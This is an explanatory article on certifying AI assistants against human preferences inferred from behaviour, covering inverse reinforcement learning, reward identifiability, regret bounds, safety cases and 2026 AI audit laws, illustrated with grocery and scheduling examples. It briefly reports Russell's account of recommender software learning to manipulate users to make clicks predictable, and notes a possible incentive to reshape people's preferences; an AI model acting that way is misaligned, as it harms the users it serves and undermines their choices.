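# Certifying AI systems against human benefit estimated from behaviour

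## What would a certificate of benefit have to say?

Certification is the practice of checking a system against a written standard and recording the result, so that people who did not do the checking can rely on it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have worked under it for decades. Some AI researchers want to certify systems that act on people's behalf against a more ambitious standard, which is that the system should benefit the people it serves. Nobody can write that standard down because nobody can completely describe what people want, so researchers estimate it from what people do, such as what they buy, what they correct, and which of two options they pick. Whether a certificate can rest on such an estimate is a question for machine learning, formal verification (mathematically proving that a program has some property), and the economics and psychology of choice.

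A lift inspector tests against a rated load, say 630 kilograms, which is set before the inspection and which anyone can look up. An inspector of a shopping assistant compares its orders with an estimate of what the household values, which she has worked out from the household's past orders. Good testing against this estimate will show whether the assistant falls short of it, but not whether the estimate itself is wrong. If it is wrong, an assistant can match it perfectly and still serve the household badly. Engineers call the standard a system has to meet its specification. Checking the system against the specification is verification, and checking that the specification fits people's needs is validation. When the specification is an estimate of human benefit, most of the difficulty lies in validation.

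### The parts of a certificate

A certificate here is a written claim that a system's regret or harm rate stays below a stated threshold, with a stated confidence, in a stated setting, under listed assumptions. Regret is roughly how much worse the system does than the best it could have done. The harm rate is how often it does something on a list of forbidden actions. A complete certificate for an imagined assistant that orders one household's groceries might read as follows.

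> System: the ordering assistant, version 3.2, with no updates after 1 March.
>
> Quantity: average regret per weekly order, by the household's true preferences, on a scale where an order's worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 100.
>
> Threshold: 5 points.
>
> Confidence: 95%. The procedure behind this certificate issues a false one in at most 5% of uses.
>
> Setting: weekly orders of up to €150 from one supermarket, to one address, for twelve months.
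>
> Assumptions: (a) the household usually picks the better of two baskets, and more reliably the bigger the gap between them (a Boltzmann model with β = 0.1); (b) its preferences stay the same for the twelve months; (c) the choices behind the estimate resemble the choices the assistant will face; (d) the assistant behaves in use as it behaved under test.

Five points would mean nothing without the scale. The confidence figure also needs its explanation, because "95%" could also mean that an analyst who has seen the evidence puts a 95% probability on the claim. The claim is limited to the stated setting, so the certificate does not cover the same assistant once it can also book holidays. The assumptions are important even though they are listed last. Assumption (a) is about human psychology, so no test of the assistant's software can show whether it is true. If it is false, there is no longer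 any reason to believe the 5 or the 95%.

### Policies, rewards and regret

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions in each situation. A simple example is "Reorder milk when the fridge holds less than a litre, and buy the shop's own brand if the usual one has run out." An inspector certifies the policy rather than any single order because the household cares about future weeks.

Analysts represent a person's preferences with a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a numerical score. Suppose the week's order affects only Thursday's dinner, which the household scores 90 if fresh fish arrives, 78 if frozen fish arrives, and 40 if nothing arrives and they eat toast.

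Since chance plays a part and outcomes follow one another over time, the score of a policy is its expected return: the total reward it collects, averaged over everything chance might do. Writing r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards in successive weeks,

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where π is the policy, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a single Thursday the sum has one term. If the shop has fresh fish four times in five, a policy of ordering fresh has an expected return of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. Frozen fish never runs out, so a policy of ordering frozen earns 78.

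Regret is how much worse a policy does, by the person's true preferences, than the best available policy:

regret(π) = max J(π′) − J(π)

with the maximum over every policy π′ that the system could follow. If ordering fresh and ordering frozen are the only two policies, fresh has a regret of 0 and frozen a regret of 2. Both pass a threshold of 5.

Now suppose that the 40 was a guess. Every order so far has arrived, so the household's past behaviour contains no evidence about toast, and the household actually scores a missing dinner at 0. The expected return of ordering fresh drops to 72, while frozen stays at 78. The policy that looked optimal therefore has a regret of 6, and its certificate is false, even though the inspector's arithmetic was correct and the assistant followed the estimate exactly.

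### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to produce behaviour. A neighbour who sees the household drive past two supermarkets every Saturday to reach a third can infer that it values something there, perhaps the fish counter or the parking, more than the extra petrol.

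Comparison feedback, in which someone sees two options and indicates the better one, is more direct. The assistant could propose two baskets and let the household tap its choice. Chatbot developers similarly collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would score or rank a system's outputs.

Neither kind of data yields preferences without a behavioural model, which is the assumed link between a person's preferences and their actions. One of the two standard models, optimal choice, assumes that people always take the option with the highest reward. If the household buys rye bread when white bread is available at the same price, then rye's reward is at least as high as white's. The model's weakness is that it doesn't allow for mistakes. If the household later buys white by an accidental tap, an analyst using this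 model has to conclude that the household is indifferent between the two loaves, because no other rewards make both purchases optimal.

Boltzmann choice leaves room for slips. Better options are exponentially more likely, and worse ones keep some chance:

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / [exp(β·u(a)) + exp(β·u(b)) + …]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options on offer. Here u(a) is the reward of option a (or, where a choice has lasting consequences, the expected return that follows from it), and β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them by their own lights. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the model approaches optimal choice. With two options the formula reduces to

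P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(a) − u(b)]))

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With β = 0.1, as in the sample certificate, the household would pick fresh fish over frozen (a gap of 12 points) about 77 times in 100, and would pick a basket 30 points better than its rival about 95 times in 100.

An analyst who sees 77 picks in 100 runs the formula backwards and works out a gap of 12 points. Had she assumed β = 0.05, she would have worked out a gap of 24 from the same picks, and she can't tell from them which value of β is right. Her estimate therefore shifts by 12 points depending on an assumption, which is a large amount for a certificate with a threshold of 5 points.

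### What "provably beneficial" means

The proposal that machines should take their goals from this kind of evidence owes most to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. His clearest example is the software that selects content on social media. Its designers gave it the objective of maximising clicks or something close to clicks, and in his account such software learns to manipulate users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. He proposes to replace the standard model with three principles, which he also sets out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

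1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell says machines of this design would be "provably beneficial". The proofs are about a mathematical model called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one payoff function but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the payoff functions the human might have, and updates it as the two interact. Unlike in plain inverse reinforcement learning, the human may act differently because the robot is there, for instance to teach it something. Russell reports that a robot that solves the game has non-negative value to the human under certain assumptions about the prior, including one about which payoff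 functions the robot treats as possible. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the robot's starting beliefs. A related result, on the robot's incentive to let people switch it off, also depends on its uncertainty about the payoff function.

Non-negative value also differs from low regret. Value compares life with the robot to life without it, whereas regret compares the robot's policy with the best policy available. A robot with low regret can therefore still leave people worse off. Suppose the best policy would earn a household 80 points a week. If the sample certificate is true, the assistant earns at least 75. A household that earned 70 doing its own shopping is then at least 5 points better off, but one that earned 78 could be 3 points worse off even though the certificate is true. A bound on regret is evidence of benefit only alongside a figure for how people fare without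 the system, so a certificate of benefit ought to include that figure.

Two of the open problems Russell lists for the programme are how a machine should act when its decisions affect several people with different interests, and how to make sure that it has no incentive to change people's preferences into ones it can satisfy more easily. Because of these problems, the certificate has to identify whose preferences it covers and at what date.

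### Where the estimate enters

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, gives a more general account of a guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. For the grocery assistant, it would cover stock levels, failed deliveries and what the household does with the food. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

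The verifier can prove safety only relative to the world model, so the guarantee for the real world is weaker if the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in a thousand and about 37% if ε is one in a hundred.

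Certifying benefit is a problem about the second component, the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so "regret below 5 points" can serve as a specification in their sense. It also meets their requirement that a system can satisfy the specification completely and then have no further score to increase. They rank possible specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. A pool of human judges using intuition is at level 1, and hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is, in effect, an attempt to reach the top of that scale without writing anything down.

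Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications. Most sources of data cannot identify a single reward function, even in unlimited quantity. Many of the learning methods are highly sensitive to the assumed behavioural model, and the learned reward function is typically a neural network that nobody can interpret. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective and so have the same problem. That is a fair defence of their programme against its rivals, but it does not help the inspector, who still has to vouch for the estimate.

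For assistance games, they suggest provable benefit to the human as a natural specification. They add that checking this may require the world model to include assumptions about how the human's behaviour relates to the human's preferences. The behavioural model would then both turn behaviour into the specification and form part of the world model against which the verifier checks the system. A wrong β would distort both in the same way, so the check might not reveal the error.

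### Proofs, statistical bounds and lists of harms

A verifier can offer a proof or a statistical bound, and the two fail in different ways. A proof covers every case the world model allows. For example, a programmer could prove from the grocery assistant's code that no order ever exceeds €150. A statistical bound uses a sample of cases to put an upper limit on how often failures occur in similar cases.

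Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate statistical evidence with an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say one can conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if failures are independent, a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without incident about 37% of the time, so the clean record supports the claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles. These bounds may not hold if conditions change. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

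A proof has no sampling error, but it is hard to get. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes highly specialised labour, and they hope AI systems will come to do much of it. Benefit is harder still to prove, because it depends on what a household likes, which the code does not determine. Someone might prove that if the household's true reward function belongs to a certain collection, then the assistant's regret stays below 5 points. Whether the function belongs to that collection has to be judged from evidence about people.

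One response is to certify the absence of particular harms and leave benefit aside. For the grocery assistant, these harms might include ordering anything with nuts, overspending and passing on the family's address. Its harm rate is the share of weeks in which any of these happens. These claims are much easier to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend early work on proving similar ones, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. For a family with an allergic child, the certificate about nuts may matter most.

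A low harm rate on that list still doesn't certify benefit. An assistant that never orders anything has a harm rate of zero, but the family has no food. The inspector could add "leaves the household without dinner" and keep adding other harms, though some researchers argue that no list can specify harm completely. Each such addition also brings the list closer to a description of what the household wants, which nobody could write down.

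### What audits, laws and safety cases attest in 2026

The assurance documents that AI developers produce in 2026 concern harm, mostly catastrophic harm. The most ambitious is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concede how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning runs but not deployment, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November,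 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It describes them alongside stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour, which is the closest any of these documents comes to addressing benefit. But a finding that a model behaves as its developer intends does not establish whether the people who use it are better off.

Laws on AI risk are moving from disclosure towards outside checks. California, New York and the European Union generally require developers to assess and disclose risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, calls it the first US state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. The bill summary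 in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) ties the developer's safety framework to catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance. Annual audits become mandatory on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An Illinois auditor will then be able to attest that a company met its obligations on catastrophic risk. That is useful to know, but none of these laws requires an estimate of what users want or a bound on how far a system falls short of it. A developer could probably comply with all of them even if its chatbot gave every user slightly worse advice than they would have found on their own.

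## How much do people's choices reveal about their preferences?

Even if the inspector of the grocery assistant could watch the household forever and learn, without sampling error, exactly how often it picks each basket in each situation, more than one reward function would still fit everything she saw. The feasible set is all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. When even unlimited data leave more than one function in that set, researchers call the reward function partially identifiable. The remaining functions sometimes differ only in ways that never affect the assistant, but they can also rank the same two orders in opposite ways.

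### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that scores everything at zero, because every policy is optimal if nothing earns any reward (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Buying rye bread every week is therefore consistent with a household caring about nothing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward function.

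Ng and Russell's remedy is to pick the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the designers chose to favour a wide margin, so a household that only slightly prefers rye could be estimated to prefer it strongly.

Discarding the zero function still leaves a large family of less obvious rivals. Take any reward function R and attach an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation s. Then define

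R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the person's action in s, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. This change is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that it never alters the best policy.

For example, a freezer is either empty or full at the start of each week, and γ is 0.5. The potential is 0 when the freezer is empty and 40 when it is full.

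| Freezer | Action | Freezer next week | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Restock | Full | −10 | −10 + 20 − 0 = 10 |
| Empty | Go without | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Full | Cook from it | Empty | 26 | 26 + 0 − 40 = −14 |
| Full | Leave it | Full | 0 | 0 + 20 − 40 = −20 |

Under R, a household that starts with an empty freezer and then alternates between restocking and cooking earns −10 + 13 − 2.5 + 3.25 + … = 4. Under R′ it earns 10 − 7 + 2.5 − 1.75 + … = 4. Leaving the freezer empty forever earns 0 under both, so the best policy is the same: restock when the freezer is empty and cook when it is full. But R describes people who put up with shopping for the sake of dinner, while R′ describes people who enjoy shopping and cook to make room for more.

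Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because the potentials cancel. Shaping adds reward for arriving at a full freezer and takes it away the following week, so over time only the potential of the starting situation remains, and every policy's total shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

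### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The size of the feasible set depends on the kind of evidence. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work this out for several kinds, assuming unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

Optimal behaviour reveals the least about a person's preferences. It shows which actions are best in each situation but not by how much, so it fits any reward function that makes the same actions best. Boltzmann behaviour reveals more because how often a person slips depends on how much better one option is than another. Two kinds of change to the reward function still leave Boltzmann behaviour the same: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping their average fixed.

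Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many numbers behaviour leaves undetermined in a close relative of the Boltzmann model. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the frequencies of the actions supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one for each situation. The freezer example has four rewards and two independent frequencies, which leaves two free numbers, corresponding to the two potentials.

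Comparison feedback can do better still. Suppose a judge compares short stretches of behaviour of every kind, including single steps, and errs in the way the Boltzmann formula predicts. Skalse and colleagues prove that her answers determine the reward of every step that can happen. If she compares only complete histories from the starting point, her answers leave some shaping undetermined. If she never errs, her answers are less informative, because they show which option she prefers but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress that the fallible judge's advantage depends heavily on her errors having exactly the assumed form.

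They then propose a test for whether this ambiguity matters. It is harmless if every reward function consistent with the evidence gives the same answer for the intended use. If the use is to compute the best policy for the environment in which the person was observed, most kinds of evidence pass. Error-free comparisons fail when outcomes depend on chance. For the household's Thursday dinner, the comparisons give the same ranking whether toast scores 40 or 0, but the best thing to order is fresh fish if toast scores 40 and frozen fish if it scores 0.

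Certifying regret is more demanding, since the inspector has to know how far an imperfect assistant falls short. Suppose a perfectly rational household always orders fresh, which is worth 80 points on average. It would do so whether frozen was worth 79 or 10, so the inspector can't tell whether an assistant that orders frozen has a regret of 1 or 70. Boltzmann behaviour with a known β reveals much more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that all the reward functions consistent with the behaviour then rank all policies identically. The gaps between policies are also the same under each of these functions, because shaping shifts every policy's total equally. In principle the inspector could compute the regret exactly, provided that the behavioural model is right and the assistant works in the environment where she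 watched the household.

### When the setting changes

Suppose the household signs up to a service that refills the freezer after every meal, so that cooking leaves it full. Under R, a dinner worth 26 points every week has a discounted total of 52, so restocking an empty freezer is worth −10 + 26 = 16. Under R′, each dinner is worth −14 points, so restocking is worth 10 − 14 = −4 and the household does best by leaving the freezer empty. An assistant that learned R′ when the true function was R would leave the freezer empty, with a regret of 16. Without the service, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 would have caused the same disagreement.

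Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem for both optimal and Boltzmann behaviour. If any action has different consequences in the new setting, the feasible set contains reward functions with different best policies there. The same is true if the discount rate changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The distance between these reward functions, which Skalse and Abate measure on a scale from 0 to 1, can reach 1 however small the change.

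The fish example shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. Suppose frozen fish scores 78 and the household's choices reveal that ordering fresh is worth 80 on average. Values of 90 for fresh fish and 40 for toast fit that average, but so do 1,080 for fresh fish and −3,920 for toast. If the shop's delivery rate slips from 80% to 79%, the average falls to 79.5 for the first pair and to 30 for the second.

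A certificate whose scale limits every outcome to between 0 and 100 rules out the second pair. The remaining pairs all give averages between 79 and 80.25 at the lower delivery rate, so fresh still beats frozen. The theorem is therefore less worrying for small changes if somebody can vouch for limits on how good or bad an outcome can be. Those limits don't help much with large changes, because if half the deliveries fail, the same pairs give averages anywhere from 50 to 87.5.

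Introducing the assistant changes the setting in which choices are made. The household made its past choices in one or two shops on a Saturday, whereas the assistant might compare forty shops every night. Assumption (c) of the sample certificate, that the choices behind the estimate resemble those the assistant will face, therefore needs separate evidence.

### When nobody knows how the person decides

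So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the behavioural model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what she could infer without knowing it. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule for turning any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, bias and error. If the analyst knows the person's policy π perfectly, she can accept any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

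Every reward function belongs to some acceptable pair, because we can always choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The household's purchases are therefore consistent with loving rye bread, hating it or being completely indifferent to it. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a system follows, there is a reward function by which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible for any policy.

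When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest, and one might hope to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Anyone who has an acceptable pair can compute π by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction. No acceptable pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
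2. A short program can build useless pairs directly from π. One combines the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero. Another describes a person who grabs the best immediate reward and who gets 1 point for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
3. These useless pairs are therefore about as simple as an acceptable pair can be.
4. Any sensible pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

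A rational household that likes rye and an anti-rational household that hates rye, but reliably buys what it hates, will always make the same purchases. Observing them in more shops would not help tell them apart, because the anti-rational household would choose what it likes least in every shop.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which those short instructions really are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the useless ones. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of that effect for chocolate and for wine. The result about mirror images doesn't need the conjecture, and it is a more serious problem for a certificate, because an assistant that maximised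 −R would have the greatest possible regret as measured by R.

Real people's preferences can be hard to infer for a related reason. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win and trusts his confidence. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would settle which is right only if we assume that she pursues her aims sensibly once she is informed.

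### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and those assumptions did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

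Even a weak assumption of this kind rules out some of the worst pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a method for learning from several imperfect people. The method selects the reward function that puts them furthest ahead of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. If the inspector assumes only that the household shops better than random choice would, that rules out the zero function, under which the two do equally well. It also rules out −R, because a household that does better than random choice under R must do worse under −R.

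The same assumption does not rule out the pair in which the household wants exactly what it does, mistakes included. An assistant that perfectly satisfied that reward function would have to copy every mistake. To rule out this pair, someone has to say which of the household's actions are mistakes. Many other reward functions may also remain, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* acknowledges of its own method. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a different approach and assumes that the reward function has a sparse or low-rank structure, which roughly means that a few numbers are enough to describe it.

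Cao and colleagues show that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that people are myopic, choosing without regard to later rewards. An inspector using such a method would infer that a household that restocks its freezer enjoys shopping. The inspector should therefore list myopia among the certificate's assumptions.

### Watching people in several settings

If the behavioural model is known, evidence from a second setting can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. The freezer example was ambiguous because restocking reflects both how the household feels about shopping and what it expects from dinner. Cao and colleagues prove that two settings are enough to separate immediate rewards from later ones. An analyst needs the policies of people who have the same reward function but different discount rates, or whose actions have different consequences. If the settings differ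 enough, she can recover the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the rewards with one potential in the first setting and another in the second could produce the same new reward function in both. The freezer with and without the refill service passes this test. With the service, a household with reward function R usually restocks and one with R′ usually goes without, so the inspector can tell them apart by watching.

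A known deadline can also help distinguish R from R′ under suitable conditions. A household that moves out next week and leaves the freezer behind has no future dinners to plan for. It will probably not restock the freezer if its reward function is R, since shopping lowers its reward by 10 points, but it probably will if its reward function is R′.

Amin and Singh show that if people choose optimally, observing their choices in several well-chosen environments identifies the reward of each situation up to a shift and a change of scale. A certificate could fix both by stating which outcomes score 0 and 100.

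These results are strong, but they require a lot of the data. The people in both settings must share one reward function, which is doubtful if the second setting is a different family or the same family ten years later. Cao and colleagues also note that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can grow into large errors in the reward. If no reward function fits both settings, an inspector can tell that at least one of her assumptions is false. She would get no such warning about the anti-rational household, because it behaves like its rational counterpart in every setting.

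### Preferences that reverse with time

All the formulas with γ assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. Research in the behavioural sciences suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the reward counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which is better than the 0 for going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

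Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. People who discount differently can be "optimal" in at least three ways. A resolute person exercises as planned, a naïve person buys the membership but then skips the exercise, and a sophisticated person foresees skipping it and never buys the membership.

Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann-style noise to each type. They show that in nearly every environment where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps, even unlimited observation of a person's behaviour would reveal too little to work out the best policy for an exponential discounter, unless that discounter weighs the next step against the present one exactly as the person does. Whatever the true reward function is, another produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. This is a problem for an assistant that discounts exponentially on behalf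 of someone who doesn't. The theorem doesn't establish how plausible these alternative reward functions are, and Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three types people most resemble.

Even if the inspector knew the gym-goer's reward function exactly, she would still have to choose which moment's preferences to use. An assistant that gets the gym-goer to exercise has a regret of 0 by her preferences when she joined and 1 by her preferences at the gym door. If it lets her go home, its regret is 2 by her earlier preferences and 0 by her later ones.

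## Can a guarantee hold for every preference that fits the evidence?

An inspector can sometimes certify an assistant without finding out which reward function in the feasible set is the true one. She works out the assistant's regret under every function in the set. If even the largest figure is below her threshold, the true regret must be below it too, because the true function is one of those she checked. With F for the feasible set and R* for the true reward function,

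regret(π, R*) ≤ max regret(π, R)

with the maximum over every R in F. The right-hand side is the policy's worst-case regret. Ambiguity about preferences can't make a certificate of this kind false. It can only raise the worst-case regret, perhaps so far that no policy passes. The inspector still relies on R* being in F, and it may not be if she has the wrong behavioural model.

### Four plans for a week

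Suppose a scheduling assistant can arrange its user's week in four ways. Each plan saves him some hours of work and leaves him some quiet hours without calls or meetings. He scores a plan at

p × hours saved + (1 − p) × quiet hours

where p, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to saving time. The inspector knows the formula but not p.

The assistant once offered him plans A and B, and he took A. If he picked the better plan, then 1 + 3p is at least 3 − 2p, so p is at least 0.4. The feasible set is every value of p from 0.4 to 1.

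| Plan | Hours saved | Quiet hours | Score | Regret if p = 0.4 | Regret if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 + 3p | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2p | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5p | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 0 | 2 |

The inspector only has to check the two ends of the range to find each plan's worst-case regret. The best available score is the highest of four straight lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. A plan's regret is that score minus the plan's own straight line, so its graph also bends only upwards and is highest at one end of the range. The worst-case regret is 1 for A, 4 for B, 0.4 for C and 2 for D. At a threshold of 0.5, she can certify only C.

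She would have gone wrong by settling on one plausible value of p. For example, p = 0.45 fits the user's choice perfectly and makes D the best plan, but D has a regret of 2 if he cares only about saving time.

Now suppose he also picks D over C. Then 2 + p is at least 5p, so p is at most 0.5. Plan D has the highest score for every p between 0.4 and 0.5, so its worst-case regret is zero. The inspector can certify that D is the best of the four plans for this user without knowing p exactly.

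This reasoning depends on the two weights adding up to 1. If the user gave every hour twice the weight, he would make the same choices, but every regret would double. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also shows why worst-case methods need a bounded set of reward functions.

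### Matching what the person already does

An assistant that makes thousands of decisions has too many possible policies to list. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give a guarantee that doesn't require listing them. They describe each situation s by k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or hitting another car. They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), where the weights w are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

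For any policy π, one can add up each feature over time, discounting later steps by γ, and average over chance. This gives a list of expected feature totals, μ(π). Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is simply w·μ(π). Abbeel and Ng then compare the system's policy π with the person's policy π_E:

1. The two policies differ in value by |w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))|.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of w times the straight-line distance between the two lists of totals.
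3. The length of w is never more than the sum of its absolute values, so it is at most 1.
4. If the distance between the lists is at most ε, the difference in value is therefore at most ε.

The weights have dropped out, so the result holds for every linear reward function of the permitted size.

Brown and Niekum tighten the bound by considering the worst possible weights, which put all the weight on the feature whose totals differ most. The difference in value is therefore at most the largest difference in any single feature, which is never more than the straight-line distance. For example, if the scheduling user has been living by plan A, switching to plan D saves him one hour less and gives him one more quiet hour. The straight-line distance is √2, or about 1.41, and the largest difference is 1. The true difference in score is 2p − 1, which reaches 1 when p is 1.

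Both bounds compare the system with the person, whose own behaviour may be far from the best available. The system's regret is at most ε plus the person's regret. An assistant that copied plan A exactly would have ε = 0, but its regret could still be as high as 1. As Brown and Niekum point out, feature matching bounds regret by ε only if the demonstrator is optimal.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that a system can closely match bad behaviour. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style in which he hit as many cars as he could. The policy learned from the nasty demonstration spent about 13% of its time in collision, compared with about 12% in the demonstration itself, and nobody would want to certify that policy for public roads.

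Still, parity's baseline is what the person already does, so unlike a bound on regret, it provides a comparison with life without the system.

### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts a collection with an arbitrary policy and then repeats two steps. It first finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops once the margin is no more than ε. The system can then pick a policy from the collection at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature totals match the person's.

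The guarantee covers that average, so one draw could give the person a policy that suits them badly. At least one policy in the collection is within ε of the person's performance or better, but identifying it requires knowing the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer look through the policies, at most k + 1 of them, and pick an acceptable one. This is sensible engineering, but a certificate would then depend again on the unaided human judgement that the mathematics was meant to replace.

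The person's feature totals also have to come from a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With ten features, a γ of 0.9, a confidence of 95% and an ε of 0.5, the formula gives about 48,000 demonstrations. If the weights are non-negative, a policy's total value can range from 0 to 10, so this ε corresponds to the grocery certificate's 5 points in 100. Each demonstration is a complete run from the starting point, and no household could provide that many.

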